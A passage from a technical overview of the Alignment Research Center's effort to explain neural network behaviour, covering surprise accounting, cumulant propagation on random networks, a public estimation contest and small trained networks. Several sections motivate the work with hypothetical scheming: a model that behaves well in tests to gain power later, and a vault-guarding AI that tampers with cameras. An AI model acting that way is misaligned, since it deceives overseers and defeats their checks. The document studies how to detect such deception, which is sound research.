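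The numbers depend on which gates the circuit could have used. There are 16 possible two-input gates, one for each way of assigning outputs to the four input combinations. If all 16 were available, noticing the final OR gate adds 4 bits instead of 1, and each of the seven matching pairs of gates also adds 4. The full explanation then totals 4 + 15 + 28 = 47 bits. This is still much better than the 110 bits for the OR gate alone, and it still passes the stopping test, because in this reference class building the circuit also required getting 47 bits' worth of choices right.

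The two reference classes disagree about the NOT pattern. With only AND and OR gates, the bits it saved just covered the bits needed to specify it. With all 16 gates, it takes 15 bits to specify and saves nothing by itself, because two gates chosen from the full set have no average tendency to preserve the opposition between their inputs. The choice of reference class matters little for the main structure of the circuit, but it decides whether a marginal pattern like this one is worth including. A long tail could consist mostly of marginal cases. If a new reference class added 3 bits to the specification of each of the thousand regularities above, all those that saved 12 bits would drop out.

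The author called this arbitrariness one obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting and mentioned a paper in preparation on the topic, but added that "the core issue remains unresolved". ARC would like explanations to be able to use several reference classes at once, and perhaps "subjective" ones that don't correspond to any exact probability distribution.

Another reader thought surprise accounting sounded like minimum description length, the principle of choosing the model of a dataset that minimises the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description given the model. The author agreed that the basic idea is the same but said the problem is different. If the data are the 256 inputs with their outputs, minimum description length would select a trivial circuit that ignores its inputs and outputs TRUE. The aim of surprise accounting is to explain why the given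 circuit, with all its gates, also always outputs TRUE. A simpler model of a network's past behaviour would not help someone worried about what that particular network might do.

The Alignment Research Center's more recent thinking also relies on compression, but takes computing time into account. Its 2026 overview starts from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A random string has very high Kolmogorov complexity, even though "it's random" describes everything important about it. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the string's structure and is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. Applied to a network, sophistication would separate the part of the long tail that needs describing from the part that one can summarize as typical noise.

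The author's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed would reproduce all its weights. Judged by length alone, that program is an excellent description, but running it means training the network again. The author suggests that useful advice might be a sequence of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC has not worked this out, and the author says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

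### Facts with no deeper explanation in the network

Accepting a lookup table for memorized facts leads to a harder problem. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025), David Matolcsi argues that this problem may be where ARC's project is most likely to fail. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming very sceptical of the agenda. ARC supported the writing of the posts and recommends them on its website.

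GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the second word usually follows the first in its training text. That pattern can be explained by the 2008 election and the history behind it, but none of that history is in the network. ARC and Matolcsi call patterns like this empirical regularities. ARC describes them as cases where some weights may have no explanation beyond being tuned to match an average. ARC also counts patterns that emerge within a formal system, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess.

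An explanation must be able to take some facts like this for granted. But "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to" is also a regularity, and it may hold throughout training. An explanation that also takes this for granted gives no information about whether the model is deceptive. Matolcsi says that ARC needs to distinguish facts that obviously have no further explanation from facts complex enough to conceal dangerous deception, but knows of no rule for doing so.

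Surprise accounting could even make the wrong explanation look better. "It behaves nicely" is short and correctly predicts a huge number of outputs. The real reason might be that the model wants power and expects that misbehaving during tests would ruin its chances. Describing this motive takes extra bits but doesn't make the outputs on training inputs any less surprising, because the model behaves equally well on them under either explanation. Matolcsi wants a language of explanations in which the claim that the model behaves nicely breaks down easily into claims about what the model wants and why pretending helps, but saw no good plan at ARC for constructing one.

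Explanations based on goals have a similar weakness. You can expect to find food in a shop tomorrow because the employees are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, even if you don't know where they buy the food. Matolcsi thinks there is no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents. But suppose an AI system has the job of guarding a diamond in a vault. "It wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent" predicts the camera footage very well, whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The explanation is short and accurate on everything observed, but it doesn't help us tell whether the diamond is safe.

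### Where to spend a limited search

ARC's automatic search for explanations would start from a generic explanation with adjustable settings, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of wires in the circuit. Gradient descent would adjust these settings to reduce the total surprise while the network is still training. The search would have limited compute, which ARC hopes to keep to a manageable percentage of the compute used for training. Capacity allocation is the problem of using this limited compute on the parts of the network's behaviour that matter.

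Matolcsi's example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but contains no theory connecting the two facts. An explanation that derives both from gravity would seem better by most standards. Suppose that each fact takes 30 bits to state and that a law of gravity implying both takes 45. Including the law reduces the total surprise by 15 bits, although nothing in the network corresponds to the law.

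A search that pursued such improvements could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics. Matolcsi points out that a search for explanations the model itself doesn't know could need arbitrarily more computation than training did, and might never reach the facts relevant to deception. The surprise accounting formula doesn't prevent this, because it counts what an explanation contains but not the work of finding it.

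In principle, ARC's stopping rule could help. If training used 60 bits of optimization to store two separate facts, an explanation that uses 60 bits to state them separately already matches that amount, and the search can move on. But applying the rule requires knowing how much optimization went into each piece of the model's knowledge, and even for the ten-parameter network, ARC had only a plausible guess at the total.

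Another idea is to explain only how the model thinks and leave out what it knows about the world. Matolcsi doubts that these are easy to separate. Sometimes the model's knowledge is what needs explaining. For instance, estimating how often a model will encounter a signal to start a coup may require understanding what it believes about the situations it will be used in. A model's thinking, like human psychology, may also have countless features that the model can't explain.

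This suggests explaining only what the model itself understands. Matolcsi worries that the idea depends on treating the model too much like a person and may not make sense. It is hard to say what "understanding" would mean for the small networks that find the second-largest number. ARC also considered working backwards from a detector of catastrophic actions, but Matolcsi says ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's signal back through the model.

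### Letting training decide

One participant in the discussion of Matolcsi's posts defended ARC by pointing out that training already solves a problem of this kind. A language model doesn't have enough parameters to store "apples fall down", "pears fall down" and every similar fact separately, so it has to compress some of them into something more general. It also has to memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack". These trade-offs result from gradient descent reducing the loss, without anyone writing rules for which facts to compress and which to memorize.

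The proposed loss for explanations would copy these trade-offs, treating a fact as basic only to the extent that training did. The participant expected this to expose deception, because a deceptive model misleads people intentionally. Its behaviour therefore results from its reasoning, and an explanation that mirrored training would not treat that behaviour as basic.

Matolcsi was not convinced. Training favors simple solutions and draws on a great deal of evidence, so it is not very surprising that it produces a useful model of the world. But a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily eliminate scheming, and Matolcsi did not see how a search for explanations could single out scheming from everything else that is irrelevant to performance.

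The strength of this answer depends on whether the scheming affects the model's behaviour during training. If the model behaves well because it is scheming, a search for the reasons behind its good behaviour has a chance of finding the scheming. But if the scheming has no effect until some later situation arises, copying the priorities of training does not direct the search towards it.

An ARC researcher responded to a different part of the objection, the question of empirical regularities. The researcher had hoped to postpone it by working on tasks that are defined mathematically and don't depend on facts about the world, such as finding the second-largest number. The researcher later conceded that no realistic application can avoid the question, because any model capable enough to be a concern will have trained on real data, but still thought it was no harder than the rest of ARC's project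 and would be easier to tackle once there is a working notion of heuristic explanations.

A second network can make the inputs mathematical as well, by generating them from random numbers. Matolcsi replied that the same problem then arises for the generator, which must itself have learned from real data, so the search could waste its budget explaining why the generator produces the text it does.

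### ARC's answer in 2026

In 2026, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, said that ARC's position had changed. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities with no explanation. This worried Christiano because one could then treat "the model tells the truth" as a brute fact too.

ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, if a chess-playing network becomes 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, ARC wants to derive that figure from how the network works, more accurately than playing out a set of games would estimate it. Under this aim, only data from an unknown source can contain empirical regularities.

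Christiano also thinks that ARC no longer needs capacity allocation to find explanations of the network itself. ARC plans to learn a single explanation during training, about as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about it. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as many bits long as the question.

This plan divides the long tail into learned structure and unstructured detail. The explanation includes all the structure the network has learned, however many small pieces it consists of. It leaves out the unstructured details, and the estimator deals with more of them as it uses more computation on a question. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the aim as capturing all the learned structure, while accepting that the behaviour itself contains an exponential amount of unstructured detail.

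There is then no need to choose which learned structure to explain, because the search has to explain all of it. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious. So far, ARC's own evidence of full understanding comes from the network with ten parameters and, less certainly, the one with 32.

Christiano's rule for facts about the data is to prefer simpler ones. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact, which the network stores in a tiny set of parameters. "This model always behaves nicely" is a very complicated fact about the data, because stating it requires a description of the model, which takes about as many bits as the model itself. If that is the right way to count, the explanation in the earlier example no longer takes few bits. It would be better to search for an explanation that uses simpler facts about the data and derives the good behaviour from the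 model's workings.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a further reason for treating the data differently from the model. Nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so someone has to measure it. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples because nothing has optimized them to deceive anyone, whereas gradient descent has heavily optimized the model's parameters to produce behaviour that looks good to people. This reasoning is weaker for data that AI systems produce, such as text written by earlier models.

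Choosing which facts about the data to learn still involves a form of capacity allocation. Christiano wants an explanation to include roughly the same facts as the model, and proposes learning whatever is needed to predict the model's loss. Gradient descent trained the model by reducing that loss, so these facts should include at least everything the model could have learned about its environment. The same method would apply to outside tools. For example, if a model relies on a calculator, the explanation can include the learned fact that the calculator gives correct answers.

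Matolcsi was no longer following the work closely enough to respond to Christiano's update in detail. ARC has not focused mainly on this part of the plan. Christiano expects ARC could test the method quickly, but only once it can explain how networks behave in purely computational settings.

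## Tests on networks with random weights

The simplest purely computational setting is an untrained network, whose weights are random, so there is no learned structure for an explanation to describe. That makes random networks the most favourable case for treating small effects as noise. If an estimate based on independence fails even here, it is unlikely to work on a trained network. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan for extending estimates to trained networks to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each small change made by training.

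Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer has n neurons, where n is the network's width. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function, usually ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and inputs are drawn independently from Gaussian distributions with mean 0, with variance 2/n for the weights and 1 for the inputs. The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over all inputs, given its weights.

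### How cumulant propagation works

The baseline is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the outputs. Its mean squared error, in units of the output's variance, is 1/N. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes 1/ε² runs and time proportional to n²/ε².

Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the input distribution, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0. It then computes how each operation in the network changes them, without running the network on any input. The means at the last layer are the estimate.

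The first operation in each layer is the weighted sum. If W is the table of weights, μ the list of means and Σ the table of covariances, then

new μ = Wμ and new Σ = WΣWᵀ

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W, fourth-order ones need four, and so on. This step introduces no error of its own.

In the first layer, each weighted sum has mean 0 and variance of about 2. Any two of them are slightly correlated because they use the same inputs. Their covariance is a sum of n products of weights, each with a random sign, and its magnitude is typically about 2/√n. At width n = 256, that is 0.125, which gives a correlation of about 0.06.

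The method makes its approximations at the second operation, the activation function. It treats the weighted sums as roughly Gaussian. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, the output of ReLU has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. For the covariance between two different neurons, the method multiplies the old covariance by each neuron's gain, which for ReLU is the probability that its weighted sum is positive. Both gains are ½ here, so a covariance of 0.125 becomes 0.031. The exact formula also has terms with higher powers of the covariance. The simplest version of the method drops the next term, which would add only about 0.0006.

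Finally, the method truncates the cumulants at some order K, setting the higher ones to zero with an exception described below. With K = 2, this amounts to assuming that the weighted sums in every layer are exactly Gaussian. After the first layer they are not, because the outputs of ReLU are lopsided. The skewness of these outputs, which is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation, is about 1.6. But the next layer adds up 256 of them with random weights, so the skewness of each weighted sum is only a few hundredths, and it is smaller in wider networks.

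This method applies the presumption of independence on a large scale, but the resulting explanation is long. At width 256 there are 65,536 covariances, 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting every ordering separately. Wu and colleagues found a way to compress the highest order, which for K = 3 reduces the list to on the order of 65,536 numbers, about as many as one layer has weights. An order-3 explanation is therefore roughly the size of the network, which is the size ARC says it can accept.

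### How accurate it is

The mean squared error of an order-K estimate shrinks like 1/n^K as the network's width n grows. Since N samples give an error of 1/N, an order-K estimate does about as well as n^K samples, apart from a constant that depends on the depth. At width 256, that would be 65,536 samples for K = 2 and 16.8 million for K = 3.

Wu and colleagues proved that their best version reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width. This is a factor of n better than sampling. The theorem applies when the depth is fixed and the tolerated squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². It also assumes a polynomial activation function. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to it. The theorem describes only how the time grows, so the gain at width 256 need not be 256-fold.

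The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers, and compared each estimate with the average of about 17 billion runs. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same amount of arithmetic. With 4 hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times better than sampling. With 8 hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. Results for two other activation functions were similar, and the method's advantage was even larger for rare outputs.

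The comparison counts arithmetic operations. The method often does worse than sampling when the two are compared by running time, because ARC made no serious attempt to write fast code for it.

Depth is the more serious weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly fit this. If this scaling holds, doubling the depth would multiply the error by 8 at order 3 and by 16 at order 4, while sampling error would not change. In narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse.

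### Small terms that cannot be dropped

The original 2022 version of cumulant propagation would not have produced these results. Wu and colleagues added two corrections for cases where the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. When they removed the corrections, the squared error levelled off as width increased, so sampling did better in wide networks.

The reason is visible in the variance of a single weighted sum in the second layer. If the neuron gives weight wᵢ to input xᵢ, then

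variance = Σ wᵢ² Var(xᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum covers all pairs of different inputs. At width 256 the second sum has 65,280 terms. They are typically about 0.0002 in size with random signs, and together they usually come to about 0.09. The first sum has only 256 terms, 0.4% of the total number. Each averages about 0.005, which is also tiny, but a square can't be negative, so they all add up and come to about 1.36. If the width rises to 1,024, the second sum falls to about 0.04 and the first stays where it was.

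An estimator that tracks only means and assumes a variance of 1 in every layer gives an average ReLU output of 0.40 in the first layer, where the correct value is 0.56. Increasing the width does not reduce this error. At order 2, the gain rule works well for two different neurons, because their correlation of 0.06 makes the dropped terms negligible. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, so the dropped terms matter for its variance, and the rule gives 0.5 instead of 0.68. This error has the same size and sign for every neuron in the layer.

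So even in a network with no learned structure, it is wrong to treat every small term as noise. The method still works because these terms are easy to summarize. For K = 1, the fix is to track one extra number per layer, the total variance. For K = 3, the fix includes a single number that summarizes the 4.3 billion fourth-order cumulants.

The Alignment Research Center says it found the details only after it had made beating sampling its goal. They came from a theoretical analysis of the error that covers all random networks at once. A trained network could have terms that line up for reasons specific to that network, and someone would have to find those separately.

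### One layer, then thirty-two

Depth is a problem because a small error in one layer becomes part of the input to the next. Take a neuron whose weighted sum has mean 1, standard deviation 1 and skewness 0.1. If the sum were Gaussian, the average output of ReLU would be

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.083

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. A small skewness changes this by approximately −(skewness/6) × μφ(μ/σ), which is −0.004 here. Ignoring the skewness therefore overstates the average by about 0.4%.

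Suppose an error of that size arises in each of 32 layers and passes through the later ones without growing or shrinking. The errors add up to about 2% (√32 × 0.37%) if their signs are random, and about 12% (32 × 0.37%) if their signs all agree. The individual errors are the same size in both cases, as were the ten thousand small terms in the earlier table of correlations.

The effect of skewness also depends on the neuron's mean input, and it matters mainly for neurons near zero, where ReLU bends. If the mean is 3 standard deviations above zero, the same skewness changes the average output by less than 0.01%, because ReLU almost always passes the input through unchanged, so the average barely depends on the shape of the distribution. If the mean is far below zero, the neuron outputs almost nothing, whatever the shape.

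### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned the problem into a public contest with the platform AIcrowd. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and that it was very confident others could improve them. Contestants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, using a limited number of arithmetic operations. AIcrowd allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

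Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of width 256, and the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. Sampling did better than ARC had hoped. The strongest published entries ran each network on around 66,000 inputs whose directions were spread as evenly as possible. This reduced the mean squared error to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a third of the error from plain random sampling. These entries are not mechanistic, because they still extrapolate from samples.

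Most of the detail comes from *A technique census of Phase 1*, a forum survey of the contestants' write-ups, and from the update that jamesrahenry (2026) posted under the same title when the phase closed. The contestant hyojun_kwon ran ARC's code at several depths. At depth 4, order-3 propagation was 46 times more accurate than order 2. At depth 32 it was only 1.3 times more accurate, and unstable. Successive doublings of depth multiplied the order-3 error by 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8, while the conjecture suggests a factor of 8 each time. At depth 32, order-4 propagation ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

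The same contestant confirmed that errors in the means pass from layer to layer at about full strength. But other contestants found that errors from different layers tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel, which makes the estimator hard to repair. In one test, trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances in a tuned estimator with the true ones, and the final answer became 8.5 times worse because the wrong variances had been compensating for other mistakes. ARC plans to improve an estimate by adding facts about the network one at a time, but here a true fact made the estimate worse. An estimator whose constants had not been fitted to its own errors might not have this problem.

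About 66 of the layer's 256 neurons were within two standard deviations of their threshold, and they produced about 97.5% of the error. This fits the one-layer arithmetic and is partly encouraging for heuristic explanations, because the error is concentrated in a quarter of the neurons. But a group called Team SOX found that neurons near the threshold tend to cross it together, increasingly so in deeper layers. An estimator that handles them one at a time will miss this. The 66 neurons form only 2,145 pairs, but nobody has published a low-compute rule for how they move together.

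Team Puffi's entry did find a compact description of something that seemed to need a very long one. It kept ARC's order-3 method and replaced the fourth-order cumulants with at most four shared patterns of variation, much like the earlier example in which one common cause replaced 50 million covariances. On 30 new networks, its squared error at layer 32 was 77% lower than that of order 3 alone and 48% lower than that of full order 4, with about a two-hundredth of full order 4's compute. It was still about eight times less accurate than using the best evenly spread inputs. The method is also not strictly mechanistic, because the team fitted some of its coefficients on 160 other networks.

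Whether the analytic methods lost to sampling depends on how much arithmetic each is allowed. In *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, a forum thread from the contest, jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic estimator with plain sampling, using the same amount of arithmetic for both, at five widths and seven depths. At depth 12, the analytic estimator was more accurate at every width. The depth at which sampling caught up rose from below 24 layers at width 64 to 48 or more at width 1,024. At Phase 1's width and depth, the two were about equally accurate.

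But at width 256 that analytic estimator takes only as much compute as 512 runs of the network. A contestant with a budget of 65,000 runs can use the rest for more samples and cut the squared error by a factor of more than 100. The extra budget doesn't improve the analytic estimator unless it moves to a higher order, and at depth 32 the higher orders barely helped. Trim_qewas found that with 64 times the budget, the best mixture of the two methods contained no analytic part.

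The same contestant also tested how well the method would do if it were given the true values at every layer. Contest scores multiply the squared error by the share of the budget used, down to a minimum share, and lower is better. With exact means and covariances, the estimator would have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. Adding each neuron's exact third- and fourth-order cumulants would have improved the score to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. The leading entry in the final results scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, more than twice as bad. An earlier leader had scored about five times better than the perfect estimator, but a final rescore removed the top two entries, whose accuracy no published technique could account for. Low-order cumulants therefore seem to contain enough information for a very good estimate, and the difficulty is in computing them accurately over 32 layers.

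These results, including the verdict against cumulant methods at depth 32, cover only the methods that people chose to write up. The score prizes gave contestants a reason to keep good methods secret. One contestant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, almost none with a public explanation. The surviving leader, whose entry is about five times more accurate than the published ones, has not published a method. Another contestant disclosed a bug that made some operations appear to use half as much compute as they did.

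### Wider and shallower networks

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that variations on sampling had tended to do best. To give cumulant propagation a better chance in the second phase, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep (1,024 neurons by 16 layers). Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. According to one contestant's post, the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, but neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published a final ranking by early December.

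On 100 of the new networks, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) compared order-2 propagation with an improved form of sampling that used 4,038 runs. Sampling's squared error was 2.65 times as large as propagation's. Propagation used 2.4% of the budget, the equivalent of about 1,500 runs. Sampling would need around 10,700 runs to match its accuracy, or about seven times as much compute.

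The entry blended 75% propagation with 25% sampling. If the errors of the two methods were uncorrelated, the blend should have 0.75² + 0.25² × 2.65 = 0.73 times the squared error of propagation alone. The measured ratio was 0.75, and the correlation between the errors was 0.04, so presuming that the errors were independent gave nearly the right answer.

Order-2 propagation used only a small part of the budget and had a squared error of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Sampling with the whole budget would reduce the error to about 7 × 10⁻⁷. But higher orders help again at this width. Tracking third-order cumulants and a simplified fourth order gave a squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ with a quarter of the budget, roughly 30 times lower than sampling would achieve with all of it.

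The conjectured error depends on the number of layers divided by the width, and the results line up with that ratio fairly well:

| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Cumulant propagation against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | about 1,000 times better |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | 10 to 100 times better |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | starts to lose at order 4 |
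| Challenge, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | loses to variations on sampling |
| Challenge, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | about 30 times better (estimate) |

In a random network that is much wider than it is deep, the small effects therefore behave like noise that a few orders of cumulants can summarize. Wu and colleagues don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the required accuracy keeps increasing.

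### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has also looked for mechanistic estimates of several other random objects, including random logic formulas (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*). For a while ARC hoped for a stronger result, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a little. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/t after t samples, so its sum over all t grows without limit, like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite, which requires its squared error to fall slightly faster than 1/t.

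That hope failed on 4 December 2026, when Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported a counterexample in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. An internal OpenAI model had found the counterexample, and they had checked it in Lean. It disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. They had wanted the conjecture to be true because "mechanistic" has no formal definition, and strictly beating sampling might have served as a test for it. The test would have been flawed even without the counterexample, because methods that use evenly spread inputs, like those in the contest, often pass it without being mechanistic.

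The result doesn't affect the random-network theorems. It also doesn't refute the weaker matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues lowered their confidence in that principle only slightly. But they counted the result against one approach, which builds an estimate by identifying independent contributions.

Wu and colleagues also made a first attempt at trained networks. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using gradient descent on the cumulant estimate instead of sampled inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the method's guarantees hold only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

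An estimator that is reliable on random networks can still be useful for detecting structure in trained ones. If a trained network's average output is many standard deviations from the estimate, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes that as a sign that training has created structure to explain. Finding that structure is harder, because particular high-order cumulants that can be ignored in a random network can become much more important in a trained one. ARC expects that the estimator would need advice about which of them to track.

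## Whether the unexplained part of a trained network behaves like noise

The weights of a random network are independent because they are drawn independently. Gradient descent then changes all of them to reduce the same loss, which gives them a common cause. After training, it is therefore no longer natural to assume by default that the small effects in the network are independent.

In the earlier example, ten thousand small terms, each about 0.001 in size with a random sign, usually add up to about 0.1. Suppose training shifts every term by 0.0001 in the direction that favours the right answer. Each shift is a tenth of the size of the term, so it is hard to see in any single component. But because the shifts all point the same way, they add up to 1, ten times the noise.

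Cumulant propagation could handle this case, because it uses the actual weights and computes the average of a weighted sum exactly from the averages of its inputs. It has difficulty when training aligns effects that involve many neurons at once, because these effects may appear only in the high-order cumulants that the method omits.

### A network with one trained layer

*Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) describes ARC's first serious attempt at a network with trained weights. The network has one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer stay random, and gradient descent trains only the weights out of it, which combine the hidden neurons into a single number, f. A final activation function turns f into the output. ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because in the worst case the trained weights make some high-order cumulants of f larger than the low-order ones,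 and an estimator that stops at a low order leaves them out.

Suppose the network has learned to multiply four of its inputs, so that f = x₁x₂x₃x₄, where the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Then f also has mean 0 and variance 1, and its third cumulant is 0, as it would be for a Gaussian. But the average of f⁴ is 3⁴ = 81, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, so the fourth cumulant of f is 78 rather than 0.

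An estimator that stops at the third order cannot distinguish f from a Gaussian, so it puts the average output at 0.40, when the true average is 0.20. Adding the fourth cumulant with the standard correction formula worsens the estimate to −0.90, even though ReLU never gives a negative output.

ARC instead describes f itself, approximating it by a polynomial in the inputs and storing the coefficients in tables, one for each degree. In the example, only one coefficient is nonzero, so the description is very short even though the cumulants are unmanageable. ARC would supply the tables as advice and believes it can learn them alongside gradient descent.

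Each cumulant of f is then an infinite sum over the ways of combining these tables. If the hidden layer is far wider than the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time available. Otherwise ARC needs a way to recognize which terms are too small to matter, and in 2025 it was still working on one. So the calculation can have a long tail of small terms even when the structure is fully known.

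### Structure plus randomness

For trained networks in general, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training selected to give a low loss, and a random part. The presumption of independence would then apply only to the random part. They borrow the idea from the mathematician Terence Tao's writing on the dichotomy between structure and randomness in the primes, and leave the details to future work.

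ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of such a split, a logic circuit with 100 input bits. A basic heuristic argument predicts that the circuit outputs 1 half the time. The true figure is 49%, which is much too far from half to be a coincidence over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. This may be because several gates reuse the same inputs and are therefore correlated, in which case the advice should include this correlation.

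Another possible reason is that only ten of the bits affect the output. There are then 1,024 cases, and getting about 502 ones in 1,024 coin flips is ordinary. The advice would include the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%, because that figure has no further explanation. The estimator would find the 49% by checking the 1,024 cases.

ARC proposes looking for a structured probability distribution from which a network's weights could be a typical random draw. The weights' sophistication is the length of the shortest description that leaves only random-looking detail unexplained.

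An example shows how this differs from ordinary compression. Recording only the signs of a 256 × 256 table of weights takes 65,536 bits. Suppose that each row and column has a hidden sign, and that 60% of the weights match the product of their row's sign and their column's sign. Recording the hidden signs takes 512 bits, after which each weight's sign takes about 0.97 bits instead of 1, or about 63,600 bits for the whole table.

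The total has fallen by only 2%, to about 64,100 bits, but the description now has two parts. The sophistication is roughly the 512 bits of pattern, and an estimator can treat the other 63,600 bits as noise.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the goal as turning worst-case weights into average-case ones. He calls many of these ideas "half-baked" and blames this on the lack of a non-trivial example that ARC fully understands. ARC's explanation of the ten-parameter network did not use a split like this. Winer writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure "will be a huge red flag".

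The proposal also has a known flaw. A network might start by computing a one-way function of its own weights, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and then work from the result. The Alignment Research Center points out that the estimator may then need a compact description of that result, which a compact description of the weights may not provide.

Weights can also look random without being random. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no feasible analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If someone scrambled a network this way, standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching training and recording each structure as it appears in the weights. Wu and colleagues likewise think that explaining trained networks will probably require access to their training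 history.

### Networks with a few hundred parameters

The networks in ARC's AlgZoo collection have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, few enough that one might hope to explain them fully. ARC released them in January 2026 as a challenge to researchers who want to understand networks completely.

The 32-parameter network, the largest that ARC thinks it more or less understands, finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Checking every region separately would be too clumsy, so the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Their accuracy estimate was about as good as one from sampling with the same compute. The analysis also let them build an improved network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

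The 432-parameter network, which ARC has failed to explain, reads ten numbers one at a time and updates 16 neurons after each. Two of these neurons keep track of the largest number so far. If their current values are a and b and the next number is x, the update is approximately

new a = a + b and new b = ReLU(x − a − b)

The pair (a, b) starts at (0, 0). After the inputs 0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, it becomes (0, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.7), then (1.2, 0). The sum a + b is always the largest input so far, or zero if every input has been negative.

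Two of the other neurons that ARC explained leave out one recent number. ARC extended this pattern by hand-building a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten positions left out. The hand-built network finds the second-largest number with 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But it needs 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network is probably not running the same method with some noise added. ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one.

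The residual here is mainly the eleven neurons ARC could not account for, and they don't behave like noise. Readers who took up the challenge found that removing almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy. They also found signs of a compact pattern. The activations follow a kind of spiral as the network reads the sequence, and a correction about a quarter as large helps distinguish the largest number from the second-largest. The spiral and the correction occupy the same few dimensions.

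This is some evidence that structure in a residual has a short description, but it is not yet a mechanistic estimate, because the readers found much of the pattern by running the network.

ARC's open challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling can with the same compute. A thousand sampled runs take about three million multiplications and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. That is a modest target, but ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

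### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Language models are far too large for this kind of analysis, but researchers can study what their existing tools leave unexplained. Sparse autoencoders, the tools that Nanda's team worked on in 2024, approximate each list of activations, or activation vector, by adding up a few features from a long learned list:

activation = sum of a few features + error

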